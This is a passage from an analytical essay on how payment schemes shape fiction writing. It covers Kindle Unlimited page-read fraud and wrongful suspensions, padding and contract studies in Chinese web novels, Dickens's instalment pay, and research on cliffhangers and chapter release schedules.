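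Neither closing accounts nor going to arbitration seems to have deterred people reliably. Some of the publishers banned in 2018 soon returned under other names. Glenn's case took more than ten months from demand to award, and he lived in the Dominican Republic. Arbitration may still be useful against a business that sells false reads to many authors, since stopping the business removes the supply, but it is slow for dealing with individual books.

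### Authors wrongly punished

Amazon's first crackdown on links caught the science-fiction writer Walter Jon Williams, whose novel *Metropolitan* had its contents page at the back, a common arrangement that left more of the story in the free sample. Amazon took the book off sale in early 2016, during a promotion for which Gaughran estimated the advertisement alone had cost $570. After Williams moved the contents page, Amazon e-mailed earlier buyers that he had corrected serious formatting and editorial problems, although he said there had been none.

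Amazon apologised for how it had enforced the rule and later said that authors didn't have to move their contents pages. According to Techdirt, very few legitimate authors were affected. Gaughran guessed that tens of thousands of books had contents pages at the back, but that counts the books at risk rather than those Amazon removed. The rule was a poor test for fraud because a publisher could also send readers to the end with an ordinary link or a footnote.

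Writers also complained that automated detection punished innocent authors. The Active Voice's *If People Read Your Book, Your KDP Account Will Be Terminated* (2016) imagines an author whose page reads jump from 80 a day to 25,000, worth about $125. A forgotten promotion or a good review on a popular blog could cause the jump, but it looks like the work of a click farm. Gaughran wrote in late 2018 that the automated systems Amazon had introduced a year earlier seemed to catch more innocent authors than cheats. Some authors lost page reads and others lost their place in the rankings.

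This could be true even if the systems were fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 authors cheat, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 800 cheats and 990 innocent authors. Amazon has always said that only a small minority cheat. If so, wrongful accusations are hard to avoid unless someone checks the flagged cases carefully.

Just Publishing Advice explains that click farms also use books by authors who have nothing to do with them, and calls those authors "prawns". If the fake accounts read only clients' books, the click farm would be easy to spot. An innocent author sees page reads rise and may then receive a warning. Amazon's report to authors breaks reading down by date, title and marketplace but not by reader, so the author can't tell which page reads came from a click farm or prevent them.

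Similar disputes continue. Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, says Amazon is closing more authors' accounts than ever, but gives no figures. The article also warns that cheats send fake page reads to rivals' books so that Amazon's systems will act against those rivals. If that happens, punishing whoever receives false reads lets cheats harm their rivals.

The closest figure to an error rate comes from the same interview, published by Author Media. Lesley Hensell, who co-founded a firm that helps people recover suspended Amazon accounts, says that roughly a third of suspensions are deserved, a third follow from honest mistakes by the account holder, and a third are false positives. Her estimate covers all kinds of Amazon sellers over 14 years but leaves out those who abandon a banned account and open another. People who believe they are innocent are also more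 likely to hire such a firm, so false positives probably make up less than a third of all suspensions.

Hensell says that KDP usually gives no specific reason for closing an account, but that most of the authors who came to her got theirs back. Larson's August 2026 guide to appeals, *KDP Account Suspended or Under Review*, draws on two terminations that Amazon reversed. Even when an appeal succeeds, the author's books may be off sale in the meantime. Most of the 2026 complaints concern closures in general, for reasons that range from copyright disputes to misleading keywords, so they don't show how often false reads were the cause.

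In February 2025, Amazon won $36.4 million in an American court from defendants who, according to Amazon's *Protecting authors against an international publishing scam*, had impersonated its publishing services. The case did not involve page reads.

### Cheating the count and writing to suit it

One book by Chance Carter, the romance publisher whose titles Amazon removed in June 2018, could produce both real and false reads. The blogger Nate Hoffelder told GeekWire that the advertised novel made up less than a fifth of the file. Older Carter novels filled the rest, and the contents page highlighted a free e-book offer on the last page. Subscribers who read the older novels produced real reads, but any pages Amazon counted when someone skipped to the offer were false ones.

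If Amazon could count pages perfectly, it would stop paying for the jump, but it would still pay for the older novels and for a dull subplot that subscribers read because they wanted to know the ending. Authors who write to increase their page counts may not be breaking any rule. More accurate fraud detection would not discourage this kind of writing, but Amazon could discourage it by paying for something other than pages or by promoting different books.

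Changing what Amazon pays for wouldn't stop the fake accounts. Under the flat fee, an account only had to get past the first tenth of a book to earn the author a full payment. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed paying for a combination of reading and high reviews, which might well reward better books. It would also have given publishers another reason to buy fake reviews. Amazon said it had already removed 769 fake reviews from one publisher's twelve books.

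## Padding in Chinese web novels and three studies of author pay

Only Amazon knows how many authors changed their writing to suit its pay rules. But some Chinese web-novel platforms have given economists records that show, for thousands of books, how much the authors wrote and whether readers kept buying. According to an article carried by NetEase, the Chinese industry had revenue of 43.06 billion yuan (about $6 billion) in 2024, with 575 million readers and more than 31 million authors.

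### Selling text by the thousand characters

The basic arrangement dates from 2003, when the website Qidian began charging for "VIP chapters". Guo (2020), in a study of standard web novel plots, writes that this tied authors' income directly to clicks. A novel still starts free, and readers who like the opening pay to continue.

*Learning in Creative Tasks* (Zhong 2024) describes one of the largest platforms. The first 20 to 30 chapters of a book are free, and later ones cost 0.03 yuan per 1,000 characters, whoever the author is. The platform keeps half. Readers can also tip authors, and nearly every book in Zhong's records had received tips, but the median total was only 109 yuan. Fewer than one in ten books had sold a print edition or an adaptation. Most authors' regular income therefore depends on how many characters they have for sale and how many readers buy them.

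Because the price per character is fixed, an author can't charge more for a better chapter. A reader who buys 300,000 characters pays 9 yuan, and the author receives 4.50. If the same story takes a million characters and the reader stays to the end, the author receives 15 yuan. Winning two more readers for the shorter version would bring the author's total to 13.50 yuan, but that is probably harder than adding chapters for an existing reader.

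Authors usually publish every day. On the platform that Wu and Zhu studied, the average author produced 31 chapters a month, or about 94,000 characters. Many have other jobs. Bi Fang, an accountant profiled in China Daily, got up at dawn every day for nine months to write the next chapter of a martial-arts novel before work. An author on that schedule has little time to cut a slack scene. Editors are unlikely to cut it either, since each editor on Wu and Zhu's platform handled dozens of books and had little control over quality. Some padding may therefore come from haste, and a different pay rule wouldn't remove it.

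### How long the novels became and how much is "water"

Chinese readers call padding "water". Hu (2017) gives the usual explanation, that authors churn out words because platforms pay by the word, so a typical online novel runs to a million characters or more. By Hu's account, writers for China Literature, the company behind Qidian, published 41.4 billion words in 2016. The company paid its 5.3 million writers less than 200 yuan each on average.

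Feng and Literat (2017) report that web novels grew from thousands of characters to millions between 2002 and 2010, while Qidian was developing its system of paid chapters. For comparison, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, also first published as a serial, has about 856,000 characters in Chinese translation. Later figures vary by platform. In Wu and Zhu's data for 2013 to 2015, the average modern romance under contract had 934,000 characters, and the averages for other categories ranged from 650,000 to 884,000. But the average book in Zhong's sample had only about 340,000, so Hu's figure of a million is not typical everywhere.

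In Wu and Zhu's figures, novels under contract were nearly three times as long as modern romances as a whole, which averaged 328,000 characters. This difference doesn't show how much a contract lengthened a novel, since the platform gave contracts to books that looked promising, and many of the others were short because their authors had abandoned them.

Payment also wasn't the only reason for long books. Guo argues that web novelists settled on stories of personal growth because these are easy to begin, move along and extend. A hero who has mastered one level of martial arts can always discover another above it. Payment by length makes such a plot attractive, but Guo also credits readers' tastes and the limits of authors' skill. Serial publication also encourages length, because an author can continue a subplot that readers are enjoying. The China Project (2022) contrasts this freedom with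 Chinese television, where producers need approval for the whole script before they start and can't adjust the story to its audience.

Very long novels may also suit the way people read on phones. Wang Xiaoying, in an essay on the longest and shortest forms of web writing, notes that writers of huge novels divide them into small pieces with sparse layouts, which readers can fit into spare moments. Jiang (2024), however, finds that short web novels have broken the long novel's dominance of the market. They move faster, but Jiang thinks many of them follow a formula that attracts traffic.

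Wu and Zhu's data suggest that authors count the characters they write. The platform Wu and Zhu studied rounds a chapter's length down to the nearest thousand characters when setting its price, so a reader who buys 3,400 characters pays for 3,000. If authors ignored the rounding, the free remainder would average about 500 characters per chapter, but it averaged about 270. Many authors apparently stopped soon after reaching a multiple of 1,000, although some may just have been aiming for the customary 3,000.

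None of these figures measures padding. A study that did would ask readers or editors which passages could be cut without harming a novel, then compare novels written under different pay rules. The claim that paying by length filled Chinese web fiction with padding is plausible, but the only support for it is complaints and the incentive itself.

The opposite claim has similar weaknesses. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Algorithmic Drive, Aesthetic Transformation and the Production Logic of Chinese Online Literature*, argue that subscription income encourages authors to publish steadily and to innovate, because they need to keep their readers. The paper draws on surveys, interviews and earlier scholarship. It also quotes Wu Wenhui, Qidian's founder, who called commercialisation the start of online literature's "most prosperous phase" and had an obvious interest in saying so.

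### Wu and Zhu's comparison of romance with other genres

The closure of rival romance sites in April 2014 also let Wu and Zhu test how authors respond when readers have more books to choose from. In the study, which appeared in 2022 as *Competition, Contracts, and Creativity*, they used other genres, such as martial arts and science fiction, to estimate what would have happened to romance without the influx of new authors:

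effect = change in romance − change in other genres

Anything that affected all genres equally, such as the summer holidays, cancels out.

*Getting the best out of the gig economy*, HKU Business School's summary of the published findings, reports that romance authors nearly doubled their monthly output of characters, published 29% more chapters and gave away 88% more bonus text, which is the free remainder above each paid thousand characters. The increase in bonus text is hard to explain as simple padding, because an author who only wanted to sell more characters would keep the remainder small.

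The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If the number of characters doubled while the number of chapters rose by 29%, the average chapter must have become about 50% longer. Part of the increase may instead come from Wu and Zhu's use of logarithms to measure output, which gives great weight to an author who goes from writing nothing in a month to writing something. Some authors may have skipped fewer months without writing much more in the others.

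Wu and Zhu tested several other explanations. Daily traffic on the platform didn't jump after the closures, so the romance authors were probably not writing for new readers. Output in romance and the other genres had followed similar trends before April 2014. The romance authors weren't simply responding to better promotion, because the increase was even larger among books that the platform's editors had never promoted.

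Investment is harder to rule out. Shao (2015), in an essay on web fiction and media convergence, describes two upheavals in 2014, the government's clean-up campaign and a rush of capital into the industry. If investors particularly wanted romance, their money could have encouraged romance authors to write more. Wu and Zhu's comparison removes this effect only if the investment boom affected all genres alike. They found that new martial-arts novels surged after July 2015, when several existing ones became television shows, so the boom probably affected that genre differently. Leaving it out hardly changed the results. They also learned from people in the industry that fewer than 2% of contracted books had any chance of an adaptation, so most authors had little reason to write for investors.

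### How novelty changed under the two contracts

To find out whether the extra chapters were good, Wu and Zhu collected about 1.2 million reader posts about individual chapters. They removed posts in which authors promoted themselves or traded compliments, which left almost a million. They then assessed the posts in two ways. First, they searched for words such as "original" and "unexpected", or "cliché" and "plagiarise". Second, they had two research assistants label 20,000 posts by hand, and used some of these to train a program to classify the rest. The program agreed with the assistants' labels about 95% of the time.

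Each book then received a monthly novelty score:

novelty = ln(N + 1) − ln(L + 1)

Here *N* is the number of posts that praised its novelty and *L* is the number that complained of a lack of it. A month with seven posts of praise and three complaints scores ln 8 − ln 4, or 0.69. The logarithms stop a few popular books with thousands of posts from dominating the results.

On average, the influx of competitors had no significant effect on this score. Romance authors wrote far more, and readers found their work about as original as before. But the effect on the score differed between the two contracts.

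Revenue sharing was the default, but the platform also bought some books early by offering unknown authors a low fixed price for each 1,000 characters, hoping that a few would become popular. At the platform's prices, an author on revenue sharing needed 2,000 readers for every chapter to match a fixed price of 10 yuan. Almost all the unknown authors accepted the fixed price, and one told the researchers, "If we don't take it, other people will."

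People who choose a fixed price may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Wu and Zhu therefore looked only at previously unknown authors without contracting experience, and left out fixed prices of 20 yuan or more. They argue that the platform couldn't predict which of these authors would succeed, so its offers were close to random. Before signing, the two groups wrote similar amounts and had similar novelty scores and clicks.

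After the influx, the revenue-sharing authors wrote much more, and their novelty scores rose modestly. In the 2018 draft, the ratio of praise for novelty to complaints, with one added to each count, rose by about 8% on one measure and 11% on the other. Authors on pay-by-the-word contracts showed no significant change in output or novelty.

"No significant change" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the draft's comparison had only 325 pay-by-the-word books, against 1,091 on revenue sharing. The estimated increase in characters for the pay-by-the-word authors was fairly large, but so uncertain that the true increase could have been zero. Their estimated novelty score fell, also with wide uncertainty. A direct comparison of the two groups found clear differences in output and novelty, so the contracts probably mattered. But all the estimates come from five genres, two of them romance,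 and an unusual development in any one could affect the results.

Wu and Zhu suggest that readers may have become harder to impress once they had more novels to choose from. That would lower every book's score and hide some of the improvement by revenue-sharing authors.

Novelty rose clearly among revenue-sharing novels that had been under contract for up to about six months when the closures began, but not among older ones, although their authors also wrote more. An author can still change the premise or introduce an important character early on, but has less freedom a year into the story. The newer books increased in length no less than the older ones, so writing more and writing something fresher did not seem to compete for the authors' effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts a loss of quality mainly when such tasks do compete.

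The platform then recommended more pay-by-the-word romances, whose authors had shown little sign of improving their books. Wu and Zhu counted editors' recommendations in archived copies of the platform's front page. In the draft, recommendations of these romances rose by more than 50%, while those of revenue-sharing romances did not change significantly.

### A bonus for writing more

Wu and Zhu studied a change in competition under existing contracts. In *Incentivizing Mass Creativity*, Li, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied a platform for serials that changed how it paid authors. The platform replaced a uniform commission with a plan that paid a higher rate for months in which an author's output reached a set threshold.

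Within a given book, chapters from months that reached the threshold kept a higher share of readers into the next chapter than chapters from other months did, even though the threshold seems to encourage padding. Under the old plan, output and retention were not significantly related.

Li and colleagues think the bonus made quantity and quality more valuable in combination. Suppose the commission is normally 50% and rises to 60% for anyone who publishes 100,000 characters in a month. At 0.03 yuan per 1,000 characters, a reader who buys all of them spends 3 yuan. The author earns 1.80 yuan from that reader, compared with about 1.50 for stopping just short of the threshold, so reaching the threshold is worth more to an author who keeps more readers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model had a similar result for tasks that make each other easier, but here quantity and quality are connected through income.

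The finding doesn't prove that the bonus made authors write better. Authors have more to gain from the higher commission when they expect readers to stay, so they may try hardest to reach the threshold in those months. A strong stretch of plot would then produce both high output and high retention, even if the bonus hadn't improved the chapters. The lack of a similar pattern under the old plan doesn't rule this out, because that plan gave authors no threshold to aim for.

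The relationship persisted over time but was weaker for authors who earned commission from several books. That makes sense if the bonus rate applied to all of an author's books. An author with a popular older book might then reach the threshold mainly to earn more from that book, and care less about keeping readers of the new one.

### Whether authors improved with experience

Zhong's study isn't about a pay change. It asks whether authors improve with practice on a platform that sells their work by length. The confidential records cover 57,206 books by 6,561 authors, all with more than 1,000 followers, written between 2005 and 2022. Zhong's main measure of quality is a form of retention:

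retention = clicks on the tenth paid chapter ÷ clicks on the first free chapter

Average retention is about 13%. Zhong compared books by the same author, controlling for length, genre and starting month. In the main estimate, retention is proportional to past output raised to the power 0.0455. An increase in an author's past output from one million to five million characters is therefore associated with retention 5^0.0455 = 1.076 times as high, which would raise a rate of 13% to about 14%. Even very prolific authors need three to five years to write five million characters.

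Authors whose first books were in the bottom quarter for retention improved most, by about 16% over five million characters, while those in the top quarter didn't improve. Some of this is probably chance, because an author whose first book did unusually badly will tend to do better with the next one even without having learned anything.

Overall, experienced authors still lost a slightly smaller share of their readers than beginners did. This is some evidence against the idea that selling text by length steadily teaches authors to pad, because if it did, and readers noticed, experienced authors should lose more. Experienced authors also wrote more slowly than beginners, although slower writing didn't explain why they lost fewer readers.

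Zhong checked whether the improvement appeared only because the least successful authors had left. Most of the sample was still active, and the improvement remained when the analysis excluded those who had stopped. Zhong also checked whether authors had learned to follow fashion, by identifying 377 hits and tracking their keywords among new books in the same broad genre for a year before and after each hit appeared. The keywords became no more common after a hit.

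Zhong's results on writing speed depend on how speed is measured. Writing 1,000 more characters a day went with retention about 3.5% higher, again in relative terms, but when Zhong used the logarithm of daily output instead, faster writing went with lower retention. It would therefore be unwise to conclude from these figures that readers reward volume.

### Why retention is a doubtful measure of quality

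Both Zhong and Li et al. treat retention as a sign of quality. This is reasonable because readers pay for each chapter and are free to stop. Zhong also found that authors with more than 5,000 followers kept only a slightly larger share of their readers than less popular authors, so reputation alone doesn't seem to produce high retention.

But retention is also close to what the authors are paid for. Under revenue sharing, an author earns money when a reader buys another chapter, and could encourage this by ending the previous chapter on a cliffhanger, even though the new chapter might be no better. A study that uses retention to show that payment improved quality is therefore partly showing that authors did what they were paid to do. Zhong's check for fashionable themes wouldn't detect this, because an author can learn to write cliffhangers without changing a book's keywords.

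The measure also covers only the first part of a novel. With 20 to 30 free chapters at the start, the tenth paid chapter is roughly the thirtieth to fortieth overall. At 3,000 characters a chapter, a 340,000-character novel has about 113 chapters, so Zhong's figure doesn't cover the last two-thirds. Padding is probably most tempting there, because the remaining readers have already decided that they like the story. An experienced author might write a better opening and pad the middle more, and this measure would show only the improvement.

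The release schedule can affect retention too. In Xinmin Weekly (2026), the web novelist He Shou says that when readers' response to a stretch of plot weakens, he publishes four or five days' worth at once, raising his daily output from 8,000 characters to 20,000. Readers who might have given up during a dull week get through it in a day and return out of habit. This could produce a month with high output and good retention, much like those Li and colleagues observed, even though readers disliked the plot.

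Li and colleagues partly address the problem by repeating the analysis with the sentiment of readers' comments, and they find the same pattern. This helps because readers who feel manipulated by a cliffhanger or bored by padding can keep buying chapters and still complain in the comments. If the bonus had only encouraged such tricks, comments should not have become more favourable as retention rose.

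However, people who have given up on a book rarely stay to comment on it. Favourable comments may also reflect gratitude for extra chapters more than their quality. Wu and Zhu found many such compliments for authors who exceeded the usual daily length, and readers have more text to be grateful for in a month that reaches the threshold. Their own score is less vulnerable to this because it is based on remarks about originality. But they count an unexpected cliffhanger as creativity, so their score doesn't cleanly separate suspense from quality either.

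Authors can also fake readers' approval. Every writer interviewed for a China Daily (2020) article on the industry said digital metrics were easy to fake. Some authors bought accounts to vote for their own novels. One experienced author said platforms seldom intervened without solid evidence, because they earn money from every recommendation ticket or digital reward that someone buys. Wu and Zhu removed obvious self-promotion from the posts they studied, but a platform that paid authors for good comments would give those authors more reason to disguise it.

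### Why pay tied to readers did better than pay for words

Even with these doubts, Wu and Zhu's novelty scores favour revenue sharing, and the arithmetic of the two contracts helps to explain why. Suppose 1,000 people buy the first paid chapter of a novel, and a constant proportion *r* of each chapter's buyers go on to the next. Over *n* paid chapters, total purchases are

1,000 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

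Zhong uses a similar formula to estimate authors' income. If each chapter has 3,000 characters, a reader pays 0.09 yuan per chapter under revenue sharing, and the author receives 0.045. Under a pay-by-the-word contract, the author receives 10 yuan per 1,000 characters. The author could finish the story in 200 paid chapters or pad it to 300.

| Version of the novel | Readers lost at each chapter | Revenue-sharing income | Pay-by-the-word income |
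|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chapters | 0.5% | 5,700 yuan | 6,000 yuan |
| 300 chapters, and readers don't mind the padding | 0.5% | 7,000 yuan | 9,000 yuan |
| 300 chapters, and the padding drives some readers away | 0.7% | 5,650 yuan | 9,000 yuan |

The pay-by-the-word author earns 50% more for adding 100 chapters, whether or not readers like them. The revenue-sharing author gains much less, and loses the whole gain if the proportion of readers who leave at each chapter rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. A more original chapter brings the revenue-sharing author more buyers for every later chapter, but the pay-by-the-word author earns the same as before.

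This also explains why competition would affect the two groups differently. When hundreds of new romances arrive, bored readers have more alternatives, so revenue-sharing authors lose income unless they respond, while authors paid by the word lose none. Wu and Zhu found little sign that authors paid by the word worked harder to build a reputation for their next contract.

Their study measured how authors responded to competition, so it doesn't show that pay-by-the-word novels contained more padding. An author who was already writing as much as possible for a fixed price would have had no room to respond. The platform also required these authors to deliver a minimum amount each month, which might encourage padding. The study also doesn't show that revenue sharing prevents padding. In the table, padding raises revenue-sharing income by more than a fifth if readers tolerate it. Their tolerance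 depends partly on how much they want to know what happens next.

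## Cliffhangers in fiction sold by the episode

A cliffhanger ends an episode just before the outcome of something important, so that readers will want the next one. Publishers sold novels in instalments long before reading apps existed, and Charles Dickens, the most famous author of such serials, is also the usual example of a writer who padded for money.

### What Dickens's publishers paid for

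Charles Dickens's publishers paid him for each instalment, usually 32 printed pages, regardless of how many words it contained. The Dickens Project's *Was Dickens Really Paid By The Word* rejects the story that they paid him by the word, which implies that he padded his books. Schoolchildren on both sides of the Atlantic are taught that story to explain why his novels are long, according to the scholar Robert Patten, quoted on The Victorian Web, a website on nineteenth-century literature.

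Dickens's contract for *The Pickwick Papers*, which began in 1836, may explain the belief that he was paid by length. According to Wordsworth Editions' *‘Avay vith melincholly’*, the publishers, Chapman and Hall, offered nine guineas for each printed sheet of 16 pages and wanted a sheet and a half every month, or about 12,000 words. That works out at just over a quarter of an old penny per word. But the publishers fixed the number of sheets, so Dickens couldn't raise his monthly income of about £14 by writing more. The Victorian Web reports that from June 1836 the instalments grew to 32 pages and the payment to 20 guineas (£21). Other accounts differ by a few pounds, but they also give a sum per instalment.

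Dickens therefore had a monthly quota of 32 pages to fill. He might have stretched a thin instalment to reach it, and Patten notes that critics have accused him of using up old stories to meet deadlines. But he earned nothing for exceeding the quota, and he couldn't easily add instalments because most of his novels followed the same 20-part plan.

Dickens's income depended more on sales than on length. A nineteenth-century newspaper account in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, reports that as *Pickwick* grew popular, the publishers paid him an extra £3,000. The agreed payments for all 20 parts would have totalled about £400. When *Martin Chuzzlewit* sold poorly in 1843, Chapman and Hall threatened to cut his pay, according to Fine Books Magazine's *Rare Book Mythbusters #1*. For *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, his last novel, he received £7,500 and half the profits on sales beyond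 a set number of copies. These arrangements are closer to a modern revenue-sharing contract than to pay by the word, and they gave him a reason to make readers want the next part.

Each part of *Pickwick* cost a shilling, so the whole novel came to £1, compared with about £1 11s 6d for an ordinary new book. Readers could also stop buying at any point. Most of Dickens's serials lost buyers as they went on, according to The Dickens Project's *The Composition, Publication, and Reception of Our Mutual Friend*.

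### Paying at the break

GoodNovel, a current app that specialises in werewolf and billionaire romances, sells its stories by the chapter. According to the business newsletter Trends.vc, such apps usually give away the opening and then charge readers coins to unlock further chapters, with the first payment at a cliffhanger. GoodNovel pays its authors a share of the revenue and offers a bonus of $150 a month for publishing 50,000 words over 25 days, so it rewards them for how much they write as well as for keeping readers.

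A reader who pays by the chapter has to decide whether to buy the next one, while a Kindle Unlimited subscriber only has to turn the page. Zhao, Mehta and Shi (2023), in *The Consumption of Serial Media Products and the Optimal Release Strategy*, describe how this works on a large Chinese platform. After the last chapter they have paid for, readers see the title of the next chapter but none of its text, and a button that leads to a menu of chapters for sale. At 0.04 yuan per 1,000 characters, a 3,000-character chapter costs less than two US cents, so the price probably deters few readers and the sale depends mostly on how much they want to continue.

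Readers can buy several chapters at once, which removes some of these decisions. In Zhao and colleagues' data, readers bought an average of 3.4 chapters of a book on days when they bought any, but the median was one. Many readers had caught up with the author and could buy only newly released chapters.

Amazon tried the same model with Kindle Vella, which opened in 2021. Readers got the first few episodes of a story free and bought tokens to unlock the rest, according to APH Networks' *Amazon Pulls the Plug on Kindle Vella, Its Episodic Storytelling Platform*. Authors received half of what readers spent on their episodes, according to *Amazon’s Kindle Vella is Shut Down For Authors*. Amazon stopped accepting new episodes after December 4, 2024, and closed the service on February 26, 2025.

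The only reason Amazon gave for closing Vella, in its *Kindle Vella Update FAQ*, was that it "didn't catch on as we'd hoped". Amazon published no figures for readers or spending with that statement. Readers may have disliked the cliffhangers or the tokens, or too few people may have known about Vella. Two similar apps, Yonder and Radish, also closed in 2025, according to the newsletter Trends.vc. But according to the same newsletter, Webnovel, which also sells by the chapter, has about 400 million readers, so readers haven't rejected the model everywhere.

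Readers of unfinished serials also risk never getting the ending if the platform closes. Vella's customers kept the episodes they had bought, and SlashGear's *Why Is Amazon Getting Rid Of Kindle Vella* reports that they could exchange leftover tokens for a gift card. Readers of Yonder and Radish lost their unspent coins.

### Whether cliffhangers keep people reading

The experimental evidence that cliffhangers work is thin, though authors and platforms tend to assume they do. In *The Role of Cliffhangers in Serial Entertainment* (2022), Wirz, Ort and colleagues showed 133 young adults about three hours of television. Most watched one of four drama series, and the rest watched a documentary. For each drama, the researchers prepared a version that stopped at a cliffhanger and another that stopped a few minutes earlier or later, when the immediate action had finished but the larger story had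 not. The cliffhanger left viewers more keyed up but did not measurably increase their enjoyment or their intention to continue watching.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, which could be worth a lot to an author with more than a hundred chapters to sell. It also compared cliffhangers with other unfinished stories. After three hours with the same characters, viewers may have wanted to continue wherever the episode stopped.

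Gambini (2023), in *UB study finds that cliffhangers keep audiences … [to be continued]*, describes two University at Buffalo studies of written stories. Nearly 500 people read the same narratives with one of three endings: the hero won, the villain won, or the story stopped at a cliffhanger. They enjoyed the cliffhanger less than the hero's victory but more than the villain's. Lindsay Hahn, one of the researchers, concluded that authors can use cliffhangers without necessarily sacrificing enjoyment. That seems fair for a single cliffhanger, but it may not hold for a web novel with a hundred of them.

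Fong, Gui and Yang (2024), in *Modeling Story Expectations*, gave 263 people two short stories of two chapters each and asked how positive and how energetic they expected the next chapter to be. Participants could then read an optional third chapter, which would take another minute or two. They were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to read on for each extra point of expected energy on a five-point scale. Uncertainty about the next chapter's mood made no significant difference. Expecting something exciting apparently led readers to continue, while uncertainty alone did not. However, the study measured only uncertainty about mood, which is different from uncertainty about events, such as whether the heroine survives.

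The closest evidence from actual sales is in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper. They measured retention from each chapter to the next, using only purchases made after the book was complete, so no reader had to wait for the next chapter. Within the same book, retention was 0.94 percentage points lower after the last chapter of a section than after other chapters. That gap is slightly larger than the one they estimated between the first chapter and the hundredth, when readers are more committed.

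A section usually ends where part of the plot is resolved, so the drop suggests that a resolution gives readers a convenient place to stop. Readers might also leave because the next section begins slowly or moves to characters they like less. The loss at one break is small, but it would add up if every chapter ended that way. Losing an extra 0.94% of readers at each of 100 breaks would leave a book with about 39% of the readers it would otherwise have at the end. An author paid by the chapter has a strong reason to put the resolution in the middle of a chapter and end on a new problem.

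### Whether cliffhangers have multiplied

Payment per episode may have filled popular fiction with cliffhangers, but nobody seems to have published a count of chapter endings over time that would confirm it. Ream, a subscription platform for serial fiction, says cliffhangers are the reason serial authors do well with subscriptions, but its blog post illustrates this with a viewer's reaction to a television episode and gives no sales figures. Trends.vc also claims that the placement of cliffhangers drives purchases, without giving figures.

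Ending chapters on a hook is a well-established convention. *MUSE* (2026) describes an AI serial-writing system that plans a closing hook for each chapter and later checks the finished ending against that plan. This suggests that the system's designers consider hooks a normal part of a serial, but it doesn't show how many human-written chapters have them or whether that number has changed.

A count of cliffhangers would have to exclude ordinary interruptions. Patten explains in a chapter on The Victorian Web that eighteenth-century publishers issued dictionaries and histories in parts that could stop mid-sentence. Those breaks fell wherever the printed sheets ran out and weren't meant to create suspense.

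Software could probably do much of the measuring of suspense in chapter endings. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) tested a program that estimates suspense from how much the next passage is likely to change the course of the story. Its estimates matched human judgements about as well as people's judgements matched one another, with a correlation of 0.71 in both cases. Researchers could use such a program to compare the last free chapter of a web novel with the chapters on either side. If payment influences how authors end their chapters, the most suspenseful endings should cluster just before the first payment. Comparing chapters within a book would avoid confusing the effect of payment with changes in fashion or genre.

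### Releasing chapters at once or slowly

A cliffhanger has a different effect on readers who can buy the next chapter immediately than on readers who have to wait for it. Zhao and colleagues studied this using the purchases of 610 readers from April to September 2017. The study covered 138 bestselling books in one romance subgenre. The books averaged 171 paid chapters and came out at about six chapters a week.

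The researchers estimated how readers decided when to visit the platform and what to buy there. Readers who could get many chapters at once read faster and were more likely to become absorbed in the book. Slow release had a different advantage, because each notification about a new chapter raised the chance of a visit by 21% on average, and visitors often noticed other books. Being listed on the homepage roughly doubled a book's chance of a sale. Zhao and colleagues then simulated other schedules, with these results in their March 2023 draft:

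| Release schedule | Chapters sold, compared with the existing schedule |
|---|---|
| Whole book at once | 18% fewer |
| Five chapters a week throughout | 7% more |
| First half at once, then two chapters a week | 45% more |
| First half at five chapters a week, then the rest at once | 18% fewer |

The best plan is to release a large opening batch of chapters, so that readers get absorbed in the story, and then release the rest gradually. The University of Toronto's summary on its Rotman Insights Hub, *To binge or not to binge, that is the question*, recommends releasing 60% of the chapters at once and puts the revenue gain at 29%. The version published in *Marketing Science*, *An Empirical Investigation of a Digital Platform’s Release Strategy for Serialized Content*, gives the best share as 40%. Both versions and the researchers' draft favour this plan, but the disagreement over the size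 of the opening batch is a good reason not to treat any of the figures as precise. No platform had systematically tried such a plan when the researchers wrote the draft.

The simulations also assume that authors would write the same books under every schedule. Rotman Insights Hub notes that the study didn't consider cliffhangers or writing quality. If a platform released the first 40% of each book together, the end of that batch would be the most valuable break in the story, and authors would have good reason to put their strongest cliffhanger there.

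Readers who had caught up with an unfinished book were more likely to give up on it than readers who still had chapters available, so any suspense created by the latest chapter wasn't enough to hold everyone. The sample included only regular customers who spent at least 90% of their money on this subgenre, and newcomers might be less patient.

### Splitting and merging the same text

Platforms can also change how often readers reach a break. *To Split or to Merge*, a study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, compared two formats of the same serialised e-books on one platform. The average book had 255 short episodes in one format and 12 long ones in the other. An app tracked how people read each version.

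Readers of the short episodes read more words, but readers of the long episodes got further through the book, highlighted and annotated more, wrote more and better reviews, and were more likely to buy something afterwards. These advantages of long episodes were greater for popular and highly rated books.

People got further through the same book while reading fewer words, probably in part because they skimmed. The researchers measured progress by the share of episodes read, so someone who skims one long episode is counted as having covered a twelfth of the book. Skimming is a less likely explanation for the additional reviews and later purchases.

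The platform listed the short version under "Genre Books" and the long one under "Novel" instead of assigning readers to a format at random. People who browse "Novel" may be more inclined to highlight passages and write reviews regardless of format. The researchers tried to correct for this using each reader's past purchases of long-format books, but those purchases may reflect the same tastes.

If the results hold, which format looks better depends on the choice of proxy. A platform that paid for words read would prefer 255 episodes, while one that cared more about whether customers came back for another book would prefer 12. Merging also puts most of the original episode endings in the middle of a longer episode. A cliffhanger there can still excite readers, but they no longer decide right after it whether to continue. The study didn't classify the endings, so its results can't separate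 the effect of cliffhangers from that of episode length.

### Telling suspense from a withheld ending

Hahn told Gambini that people enjoy the resolution of suspense, not suspense itself. This helps distinguish a good mystery from a story that merely keeps readers waiting. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) presents a story-writing system that tracks the questions readers are likely to have. For each question, the system chooses whether the next passage will answer it fully, answer part of it, give a clue to the answer, or add nothing.

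Suppose a chapter ends as the heroine opens a letter from her missing brother. If the next three chapters gradually reveal where he is and why he left, readers are getting something for their money. If interruptions keep her from reading the letter for three chapters, they are paying for delay. Both versions might sell the same number of chapters, at least for a while, so sales right after the cliffhanger can't show which one readers resented. Records from later in the book would be more useful.

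| Record | If readers valued the suspense | If they resented the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests after the next chapter | Few | Many |
| Where readers abandon the series | Scattered through the book | Clustered after repeated delays |
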